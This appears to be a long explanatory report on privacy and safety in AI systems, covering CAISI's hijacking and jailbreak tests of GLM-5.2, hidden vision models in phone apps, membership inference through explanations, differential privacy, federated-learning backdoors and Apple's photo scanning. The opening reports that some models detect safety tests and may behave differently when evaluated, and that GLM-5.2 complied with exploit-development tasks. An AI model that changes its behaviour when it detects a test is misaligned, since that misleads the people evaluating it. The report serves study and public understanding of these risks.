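GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than one might expect from the DeepSeek results. For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, but none of the 31 worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models.

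The model refused most of the 30 malicious cybersecurity requests that CAISI sent it, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 both ran on the tester's servers. DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. Self-hosting alone therefore doesn't show whether a model will resist attacks.

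CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how a self-hosting customer would receive it. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between them, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the filters. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place. People who host the model themselves can remove those refusals, so CAISI's results understate how easily someone could misuse it.

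CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Some of its tests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. But it also published a hijacking result that is favorable to a Chinese model.

Some models may also behave differently when tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect evaluations. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, the results will understate how often it complies with harmful requests.

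### Who tests a downloaded model

A hospital that downloads a model will seldom find published safety results for it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could find a published safety result for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had one by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately.

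The hospital may not know which model it has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, and that those products carry the original's training and behaviour. The report argues for a policy against Chinese models and doesn't test any, but the warning would apply to open models from any country.

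eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running the model must manage logging, monitoring and adversarial testing themselves. Some have good reason to accept that work. Lawfare describes a company that analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack on its systems using a self-hosted open-weight model, and so kept sensitive data from going to anyone else.

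### Hidden vision models in TikTok and Instagram

Unlike the organisations in those cases, users of TikTok and Instagram did not know that they were running a model. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how researchers spent about two years finding out what the two apps do with pictures on an Android phone.

The apps' makers had disguised their code, and existing methods for finding AI models in apps failed. So the researchers built a custom version of the phone's operating system that recorded everything each app did. They used the apps normally, looked for signs that a model was running, and then tested the models on pictures they supplied themselves.

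TikTok ran a vision model whenever the camera was open and a face was in view. The model examined every frame, even before the user had recorded anything, and estimated the person's age and gender. The app wrote the results to an encrypted file. The researchers found no evidence that the data left the phone.

They then showed the model hundreds of thousands of faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by age, gender and race. On average, the model estimated that babies and toddlers were 13, the minimum age for a TikTok account. If TikTok used these estimates to check ages, young children could easily pass. The model was also highly inaccurate about the gender of Black people.

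Instagram's model ran when a user selected an image for a Reel, a short video post, even if the user never posted it. It scored the image for more than 500 concepts, such as "beard", "crucifix" and "Great Wall of China". The researchers made artificial images of people of different races and found that the model strongly associated an Asian woman with the Great Wall. When they checked again after publishing, they found a newer model with more than 1,500 concepts.

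The TikTok result is an unusually clear case of data staying local without the system being transparent. As far as the researchers could tell, the images stayed on the phone, as a privacy-minded user would want. But users had no way of knowing that a model was estimating their age, and the estimate could be badly wrong.

The study covers only two apps on one operating system, and it shows what the models computed, not what the companies did with the results. For TikTok alone, the column says there was "no evidence" that data left the phone, which is weaker than proof that it stayed there. An app can also keep raw data on the phone but send out what it has inferred from that data. The column gives the example of Cisco's Webex, which the researchers had earlier found extracting measurements from the microphone's audio while users were on mute. Cisco stopped after they reported it.

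The researchers also showed their findings to 21 users of the apps, all of whom wanted more transparency. The users objected more to TikTok's model because it ran without them doing anything. According to *Impressively Scary* (2025), 17 of the 21 answered a follow-up survey. Eight said that they used the apps less, and one had uninstalled TikTok. With so few people and no comparison group, these answers can't show how most users would react.

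Having the models on a phone did let the researchers examine them, but it took specialists and a modified operating system to do it.

### Explanations that reveal training data

Transparency can also work against privacy. Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records and explains each prediction. If the explanations reveal whose records were in the training data, they also reveal who went to the clinic.

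In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019, conference version 2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether a model's explanations could help an attacker who already has a person's record find out whether the model was trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference. The explanations they studied give each feature of the input, such as age or blood pressure, a number for how much it influenced the output.

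The attack relies on the fact that models are usually more certain about examples they trained on. When a model is certain, a small change to any one feature barely affects the output, so all the numbers in the explanation are close to zero. Shokri and colleagues measured how far the numbers spread around their mean:

Var(v) = (v₁ − μ)² + (v₂ − μ)² + … + (vₙ − μ)²

Here v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in the explanation and μ is their mean. For example, the explanations (0.1, 0, −0.1) and (2, −1, −1) both have a mean of 0, but the first has a spread of 0.02 and the second has a spread of 6. An attacker who sets the threshold at 1 would guess that the first record was in the training data and the second was not.

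The test consisted of 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the records came from the training data, so guessing which ones did would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. It failed on two sets of images, and did no better than guessing on census data and records of diabetic patients.

Overfitting explains much of this pattern. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning rules that also work on new ones. The Texas model was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, and the attacker could detect that difference. The census model scored 85% on both.

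Explanations by example, which show the training records that most influenced an output, leaked far more. For data with many features, an attacker could reconstruct almost the whole training set with enough queries. Unusual records influence the model more, so records from minorities were at particular risk.

A stronger attack has since worked on images, where the earlier one failed. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, used it to test 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. They set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the images that were not in the training data. At that setting, guessing would catch 0.1% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with an explanation method called SmoothGrad, the older attack caught 0.2% of the training images and the new one caught 10.4%. In the original study, every attack on SmoothGrad had failed.

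These figures lean towards the worst case, because Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and reported the best run. One of the three datasets consists of traffic signs, which are not personal data. The results show that explanations of image models can leak information, but they do not show how much a hospital's system would leak.

The same study suggests that one may not have to choose between privacy and explanation. The researchers adjusted the explanations by cutting extreme numbers, removing very small ones and adding a little random noise, or by changing the method's settings. This reduced the leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average, measured by how steady they remained when the input changed slightly. Nobody tested whether people still understood them. Some methods still leaked. With Anchors, which explains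 an output by an if-then rule, the attack caught 20% of the training images in one dataset, down from 43%.

### Differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

Encrypting a prompt does not change the model, but differential privacy, which protects people whose data was used for training, does change it and can make it less accurate.

A procedure is differentially private if its result would be almost as likely with any one person's data left out. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

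Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can reveal about anyone. δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

The same idea applies to a single answer in a survey with coin tosses, where the comparison is between two possible truths about one person. A clinic asks its patients whether they use illegal drugs, and each patient tosses a coin in secret. Patients who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who uses drugs then says "yes" with probability 0.75, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.25, so a "yes" is weak evidence about any one patient. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0.

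The clinic can still estimate how many patients use drugs. If 10% do, about 30% will say "yes", because 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3. The clinic works backwards from 30% to 10%. With 10,000 patients, the coin tosses usually shift this estimate by less than 1.7 percentage points. But if the clinic wants the figure for a minority of 100 patients, the error can reach 17 points, which makes an estimate of 10% useless.

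Training a model with differential privacy has a similar effect. Each training example contributes an adjustment to the model's parameters. The usual method, DP-SGD, scales down any adjustment above a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total. Examples the model predicts poorly tend to produce the largest adjustments. If the limit is 1, a typical example's adjustment of 0.5 is unchanged, while an unusual example's adjustment of 5 is cut to 1. The noise also obscures the contributions of small groups more easily than those of large ones.

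In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) tested how differential privacy affects accuracy on several tasks, including recognising gender in photographs and judging the mood of tweets. Accuracy fell most for groups with few examples in the training data. The gender model, for instance, was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap.

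In a later paper, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) started with models already trained on large public datasets and used differential privacy only for the final training on sensitive images. Their medical models showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary models did. Differential privacy therefore doesn't always produce the disparity that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, but the disparity remains a risk to test for in each system.

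Training with differential privacy still lowers average performance. Ben Hmida and colleagues' image models lost between 2.5% and 10% of their performance, depending on the dataset. They did not break down this loss by group, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier finding about minorities.

Their results also show why a buyer should ask for the value of ε. They used ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, a result can be almost 3,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of people outside the training data could catch more than 99.9% of those in it without breaking that guarantee. In practice, the protection was usually much better. It cut the share of training images that the attack caught from 10.4% to 0.2% for SmoothGrad explanations, but only from 45% to 42% for Anchors.

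### Secure aggregation and hidden updates

In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends the changes to the model, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates from many phones. A keyboard app can learn new phrases this way without uploading what anyone typed, but an update can still reveal something about the data used to produce it.

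Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a practical version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 7, and the secret numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 90 for B and C:

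- A sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72
- B sends 3 − 50 + 90 = 43
- C sends 7 − 20 − 90 = −103

The server adds these up and gets 12, which is also the sum of 2, 3 and 7. The secret numbers cancel, so the server can compute the total but not any individual phone's update. Real updates contain millions of numbers, and the full method also works when some phones lose their connection halfway through.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, including any designed to corrupt the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that one malicious participant, selected for a single round of training, could make the shared model respond to certain inputs with wrong answers the attacker had chosen. The model still did well on its ordinary task, so a general accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

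Researchers have since restored part of this oversight without giving up privacy. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023), each device sends a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is no larger than a set limit. In the example above, with a limit of 10, the server would accept C's update of 7 and reject one of 700 without seeing either number. This stops one participant from overwhelming the rest, but a harmful update within the limit is still accepted.

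## Experiments on how people read privacy signals

The best evidence that people mistake privacy for safety comes from the padlock that web browsers long displayed beside a site's address. The padlock meant only that the site used HTTPS, which stops others on the network from reading or altering what passes between the browser and the site, whether or not the site's owner is honest.

### What people thought the padlock meant

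In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. They showed everyone the padlock and asked them to tick all the meanings they thought it had. Of the participants, 70% ticked the correct answer, that the connection was secure, but 74% ticked that the website was secure, and 51% that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing else, while 59% expected other protections as well. The remaining 30% expected only other protections, such as a defence against phishing.

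Google first published the 11% figure in July 2021, when Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark announced a trial of a different icon. The test was strict and counted anyone who ticked both "the connection is secure" and "the website is secure" as mistaken, even though people could easily take the two phrases to mean the same thing. The figure therefore doesn't show that the other 89% took the padlock for a sign of honesty.

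An experiment in the same survey gives stronger evidence. Each participant saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop, randomly assigned to show a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the neutral icon and 50% with no icon. The shop was otherwise the same, so the padlock accounts for the difference, although some of it may reflect suspicion when a familiar icon is missing.

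The researchers then showed participants Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure and gave details of the site's certificate and cookies. Among people who had remarked on the missing padlock, the share willing to order rose from about 20% to 78%. Even an accurate statement about the connection can apparently make people trust the seller. The shop in the survey was legitimate, but Chrome would show the same message for a scammer's site that used HTTPS.

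In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023), Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with an icon commonly used for settings, starting with version 117 in September 2023. Google thought the new icon would not imply "trustworthy". Chrome would still warn people about sites without HTTPS.

### How scammers devalued the padlock

A phishing site imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords and card numbers. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes the security firm PhishLabs' counts of these sites. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018), almost a quarter of the 54,631 phishing sites that PhishLabs examined used HTTPS, up from less than 3% a year earlier. The share was 82% in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021). By 2023, according to Google, "nearly all" phishing sites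 used HTTPS.

HTTPS requires a certificate, and scammers could get one free. In the 2021 count, 90% of the certificates on phishing sites were the most basic kind, for which the issuer checks only the web address, not who is behind it.

A rough calculation shows how much less the padlock came to reveal about a site. Suppose one site in 100 is a phishing site. If 3% of phishing sites and 50% of honest ones have a padlock, the chance that a site with a padlock is a phishing site is

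(0.01 × 0.03) / (0.01 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.06%

If the shares are 82% and 95% instead, the chance is about 0.86%, barely below the 1% for any site. People who took the padlock as a sign of honesty may therefore have been roughly right in 2016, because few scammers used HTTPS. The padlock's meaning did not change, but their rule stopped working when scammers adopted HTTPS.

### People who ignored the padlock

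Many people ignore such signals. Only 44% of the participants who saw the padlock mentioned it when they explained how they had judged the shop. Most talked about how the site looked or what it contained. In an earlier experiment described by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, Schechter and colleagues removed the padlock from a simulated banking site, and every participant still typed in their password.

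Other research they cite points the other way. Ma and colleagues found that more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser displayed signs of HTTPS. The size of the padlock's effect in everyday browsing is uncertain, since survey questions about trust prompt people to look for clues they might otherwise miss.

### Privacy controls and what people reveal

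Privacy signals can also affect how much people disclose. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, reports three experiments with university students that tested whether a feeling of control makes people reveal more, even when it doesn't make them safer.

In the first experiment, researchers invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a new campus website. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group's answers were less likely to be published, yet those students answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers argue that they disclosed less because leaving publication to chance took away their sense of control.

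In the second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers also varied who could see the website. Students whose profiles might appear answered fewer intrusive questions when both students and faculty could see the site than when only students could. Adding faculty made much less difference among students who knew their profiles would appear.

In the third experiment, researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others had a box to tick if they agreed to publication. All the students with a single box for the whole survey ticked it, and they allowed the researchers to publish more sensitive answers than the students without a box did. Students with a separate box for each question disclosed the most. One group could also choose whether to publish their gender, age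 and country of birth, which would make them easier to identify, and all of them agreed.

Brandimarte and colleagues compare this to drivers who wear seat belts and then drive more recklessly. A chatbot user who sees a "delete chat" button might likewise confide more, although the button doesn't let her control what the company does with the chat before she presses it. But the experiments measured what students disclosed, not whether they trusted a system's answers, and they took place about a decade before ChatGPT.

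Privacy assurances can also make people disclose less. Brandimarte and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which such assurances made people "clam up", while a survey that felt informal got them to reveal more. One possible reason is that a promise of confidentiality reminds people that there is something to worry about.

### Explanations of encryption and secure hardware

Companies could try to prevent misunderstandings by explaining their technology better. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of trusted execution environments (TEEs) on 966 American adults in two online surveys. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would collect their personal data and protect it with a TEE in the cloud. For about half, the technology involved AI.

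The first survey compared twelve explanations, which differed in how technical they were and whether they named a specific threat that a TEE prevents. The explanations barely differed in their effect on people's willingness to take part or buy the device. In every scenario, between 20% and 22.4% were definitely willing, and between 24% and 28.3% thought their data would be completely safe. Non-technical wording made people feel significantly safer in only one scenario, the smart home device without AI.

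Participants understood a TEE's features better than its limits, correctly answering 86.5% of the questions about features but only 71.5% of those about limits. In the second survey, some participants also received an FAQ. It helped them answer several questions about features but made them more likely to get some of the questions about limits wrong. A company that adds more detail about its protections could therefore lead customers to overestimate them.

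The second survey also asked what made people feel their data was safe. Among those who had received information about TEEs, 80.3% said the TEE did, compared with 52.3% of those who had received none. But the information had no significant effect on their willingness to use the technology, perhaps because many of their worries had nothing to do with TEEs. One participant asked, "What kind of process ensures that the researchers will not share my data?" A TEE can keep out intruders without preventing authorised people from misusing what they learn. Another participant said the words "trusted environment" made them suspicious.

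These results are evidence against the idea that people believe whatever a company tells them about privacy. But every participant read that a TEE would protect the data, so the surveys can't show how people would have reacted without one. The safety questions were also about the data, and participants didn't have to judge whether the AI would give correct or harmless answers.

Research on other privacy technologies has had similarly mixed results. McCall and colleagues review several studies that tried to explain differential privacy to non-experts. In one, explanations helped, though participants struggled with the jargon. In another, metaphors made the idea easier to understand but could also create misconceptions. Akgul and colleagues used short texts to improve people's understanding of encryption, but concluded that the texts had slightly oversold encryption. Distler and colleagues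 found that explaining encryption doesn't necessarily make people feel more secure.

### What chatbot users believe about confidentiality

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Nearly all were concerned about privacy, but what they did about it depended more on what they knew than on how worried they were. In an experiment where they chose between assistants with different features, they placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping humans out of their conversations, and a lower value on keeping models out. Since companies use human reviewers partly to investigate abuse, these users would be paying to remove one form of misuse monitoring.

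Other surveys suggest that many people confide in chatbots without understanding the risks. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a Consumer Reports survey, 45% of American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information, but people could hold that view while knowing that companies do store it. None of these figures measures how many users think their chats are confidential.

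The companies' own privacy signals don't help users much. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis also asked each chatbot whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. All five called the risk very low or extremely low but recommended precautions, such as using a code name for a new concept.

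Small interview studies help explain why people confide in AI anyway. *Generative Confidants* (2026) followed 24 people who used AI for emotional support, and 17 said they felt safer from judgement and unwanted sharing with AI than with other people. One thought that AI was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". That is reasonable if the concern is gossip among friends, but it overlooks the company that provides the AI. Some users of AI companions interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said that feeling emotionally safe sometimes made them pay less attention to what the company might do with their data. This reverses the padlock mistake, because these users felt safe first and worried less about privacy as a result.

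### From the padlock to AI labels

The padlock experiment shows that people can take a sign of a private connection as a reason to trust whoever is at the other end. An "on-device" or "encrypted" label on a chatbot can lead people to make a similar mistake. A bad product can also easily qualify for such a label, because anyone can download an open model and build an app that runs it on a phone.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect with AI. Browsers had displayed the padlock since the 1990s, so people had learned to look for it and to worry when it was missing. AI companies use many words for privacy, and few users would notice if one were missing. Customers also have more reason to doubt an AI company's privacy claims, because the company is describing its own product, whereas the browser displayed the padlock on other companies' sites.

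Chatbot users can also draw on experience. Zou found that people who used both Claude and a competing assistant rated Claude as more trustworthy in every comparison, and that Claude's users rated it far higher than non-users did. Zou concludes that people come to trust an assistant by using it, though people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to choose it. But experience is a poor guide to rare mistakes. Someone who has had a hundred good answers about recipes has learned little about whether the chatbot will be right about which painkillers are dangerous to take with warfarin.

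None of these studies isolates the effect of a privacy label on how safe or accurate people think an AI system is. An experiment could show two groups the same wrong answer about ibuprofen and warfarin, with "Runs privately on your phone" above it for only one group, and ask both whether they would take the pill. If the label raised the share who said yes from 50% to 74%, as the padlock did for orders from the online shop, about 60 people per group would usually be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a rise of five percentage points would take more than 1,500 people per group.

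## Technical tests of scanning on the user's device

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) notes that police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for client-side scanning since 2018, but that Apple was the first to propose a concrete design. Apple never launched the system, but outsiders could test it because Apple had published the design and part of the code was already on its phones.

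### How Apple's system would have worked

Apple (2021) describes these steps:

1. Child-safety organisations in at least two countries supply perceptual hashes of confirmed abuse images. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations in two different countries have both supplied, so that no government can add a picture on its own.
2. Apple encrypts, or "blinds", this list and ships the same copy to every iPhone inside the operating system.
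3. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its hash with a program called NeuralHash and compares it with the blinded list.
4. The phone puts the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
5. Once an account has more than about 30 matches, Apple's servers can open the vouchers of the matching photos, and only those.
6. The servers check the low-resolution copies with a second perceptual hash, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation. In the United States, this is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

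A user who turned off iCloud Photos would avoid the scan altogether.

NeuralHash uses a neural network to reduce a picture to 96 bits. A colour photo and its black-and-white copy should get the same bits.

The comparison in step 3 uses private set intersection, a technique for finding the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. For example, suppose an abuse image has the hash 3 and Apple's secret number is 2. Apple raises the hash to the power of its secret number and puts the result, 3² = 9, on the phone. The phone has a photo whose hash is also 3, and it picks its own secret number, 4. It locks the voucher with the key 9⁴ = 6,561 and sends Apple the number 3⁴ = 81. Apple computes 81² = 6,561, which is the key. If the photo's hash were 5, the phone would send 5⁴ = 625, and Apple would get 625² = 390,625, which does not unlock the voucher.

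The phone's owner cannot find out which of these happened, because nobody without Apple's secret can tell that the 9 came from a 3. (With numbers this small anyone could guess. The real system uses operations that nobody knows how to reverse in practice.)

A second lock enforces the threshold through threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. For a threshold of two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose one voucher contains the point (1, 10) and another the point (2, 13). Countless lines pass through either point, but only one passes through both, and it crosses the axis at 7. A threshold of 30 would use a curve that takes 30 points to determine. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2021) calls the combination of the two techniques a new variant of private set intersection. Phones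 would also upload some dummy vouchers to prevent Apple from counting an account's matches before the account reached the threshold.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) argues that scanning photos on the user's device is more private than scanning them in the cloud, because Apple learns nothing about a user's photos unless that user has a collection of known abuse images.

### The chance of wrongly flagging an account

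Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with hashes from NCMEC's collection and got three false matches. It got none from about 500,000 images of adult pornography. As a safety margin, it then assumed a rate of one false match per million photos. That is about 33 times the measured rate, though Apple describes the margin as two orders of magnitude. It chose the threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

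Suppose someone stores 100,000 innocent photos, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1. If the matches are independent, the standard formula for rare events gives the chance of at least 30:

P(30 or more) ≈ e^(−0.1) × 0.1³⁰ / 30! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³

Here 30! means 30 × 29 × 28 and so on down to 1. At the same error rate, a library would need about 5.8 million photos before the chance reached one in a trillion. This supports Apple's arithmetic for this kind of accident.

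But photos in a library are often not independent. People take them in bursts, and a perceptual hash should give near-identical pictures the same fingerprint. If someone takes 30 photos of a toddler in the bath within a minute and one falsely matches, the other 29 may well match too. In an extreme case, all 100,000 photos would come in bursts of 30, and each burst would match as a whole or not at all. With about 3,333 bursts, the chance of reaching 30 matches would be about 3,333 in a million, or one in 300. The chance for a real library lies somewhere between this figure and the one for independent photos.

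The one-in-a-trillion figure does not apply to deliberate collisions. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, anonymous people had made pictures that shared a hash with a quite different image. An enemy who got 30 such pictures into someone's library could push the account over the threshold. Apple planned for this with a second hash, which it would keep secret, and with human reviewers, who would see that the pictures were harmless. The user's protection would then depend on an employee's judgement.

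### Tests on photographs of faces

It matters what Apple's 100 million test photos showed, but Apple didn't say. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran it on about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces and as many pictures without people. They also tested PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that more than 150 organisations use to find abuse images. PhotoDNA treats two pictures as a match if their hashes are close enough, so its errors depend on where the user sets the limit.

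They counted two kinds of error. A false collision occurs when different pictures match, and a miss occurs when near-identical pictures don't. The pictures without people produced no false collisions with either hash. The faces did:

| Hash | Pictures | False collisions | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | Faces | 12 | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash | Heavily blurred faces | 270 | 47.3% |
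| PhotoDNA, strict limit | Faces | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, looser limit | Faces | 32 | 17.8% |

An ideal 96-bit hash can be expected to process about 280 trillion pictures before its first collision. NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000 pictures of unblurred faces. Each bit was 1 about half the time in pictures without people, but in faces, 30 of the 96 bits leaned heavily towards 0 or 1, and many pairs of bits tended to agree or disagree. As a result, NeuralHash told faces apart only about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash would.

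These results don't contradict Apple's three false matches in 100 million. The 200,000 faces form about 20 billion pairs, so 12 collisions amount to one per 1.7 billion pairs. If the list contained a million similar portraits, about one in 1,700 new portraits would falsely match, and a library of 100,000 portraits would produce about 59 false matches, nearly twice Apple's threshold. No real library or abuse list consists only of similar portraits, but the example shows how far the error rate for a particular person's photos can be from the average.

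Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results. Nobody has confirmed that the results hold for abuse images, which the researchers asked to test but could not. The share of misses also depends on which pictures the researchers included and how they counted matches. The "near-identical" pictures included separate shots in almost the same pose, which a scanner for copies could reasonably ignore, and for NeuralHash the researchers counted only exact matches. Accepting near matches would catch more copies but also produce more false collisions, as PhotoDNA's two rows show.

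The European Commission repeated an estimate that the PhotoDNA hash produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this estimate to a 2019 report by one of the hash's creators, who did not explain how he had arrived at the figure.

### Altered pictures and leaky hashes

People who share abuse images have a reason to alter them until they no longer match. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost invisible changes were enough to do this for 99.9% of the images. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes attacks that almost always succeeded, both in making altered copies escape PhotoDNA and in making harmless pictures match.

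Defences are improving. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, added protection to eight existing hashes and tested it against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. The attackers' success rate fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. However, half of the method consists of making tiny changes to a picture before anyone publishes it. A photographer can do that to protect her copyright, but a child-protection organisation usually can't, because an abuse image is already in circulation when it first sees it. Attackers would therefore probably succeed more than 11.8% of the time with abuse images.

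Hashes can also reveal information about the pictures they were made from. Abelson and colleagues describe a demonstration that a PhotoDNA hash can yield a grey thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels, which is sometimes enough to identify a person. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) demonstrates similar attacks on four well-known hashes. Client-side scanning makes this particularly dangerous, because a hash list stored on every phone could expose the children in the images. Apple blinded its list partly to address this problem, and NeuralHash's short hashes also contain less information to recover.

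For high-stakes uses, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that a person verify matches. That is practical only if there are few enough matches for people to check.

### Searching for new material

NeuralHash cannot find new material. That takes a classifier, a model trained to recognise a type of picture. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abusive items and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, and a messaging service runs it on a billion items, of which 1,000 are abusive:

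- False flags: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000
- True flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, and the scanner misses 100 abusive items. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work for one person. Abelson and colleagues note that messaging systems carry many billions of messages a day, so this many flags could build up in a single morning.

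The result depends heavily on how rare abuse is. With 100,000 abusive items in the billion instead of 1,000, about 8% of the flags would be correct. With 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall more than a thousandfold for half the flags to be correct.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches would not protect innocent users of such a system. The library of 100,000 innocent photos, which had 0.1 expected false matches with NeuralHash, would have 100 with this classifier, so its owner would almost certainly exceed the threshold. Parents with many photos of small children at the beach would also get far more false flags than people who photograph birds.

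### The case in *Bugs in our Pockets*

*Bugs in our Pockets* is by 14 computer scientists and security experts, including several inventors of modern cryptography. They praise Apple for publishing its design and for postponing the release after outsiders found weaknesses. But they reject client-side scanning on every phone, whoever designs it.

Their central argument is that scanning on the device amounts to bulk interception. A wiretap normally requires a warrant against a particular suspect, while a scanner searches everyone's pictures without suspicion. In their view, end-to-end encryption (E2EE) doesn't change this, because the search takes place before the messages are encrypted. A scanner on the phone could also search more than an interceptor reading messages in transit, including files that the owner never meant to send to anyone.

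They also argue that the limits on scanning depend on policy. Whoever controls the list can add other pictures, and a software update could extend the scan to text or video. Apple's two-country rule would not stop two allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, from submitting the same hashes, and Apple could drop the rule or lower the threshold under pressure. Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

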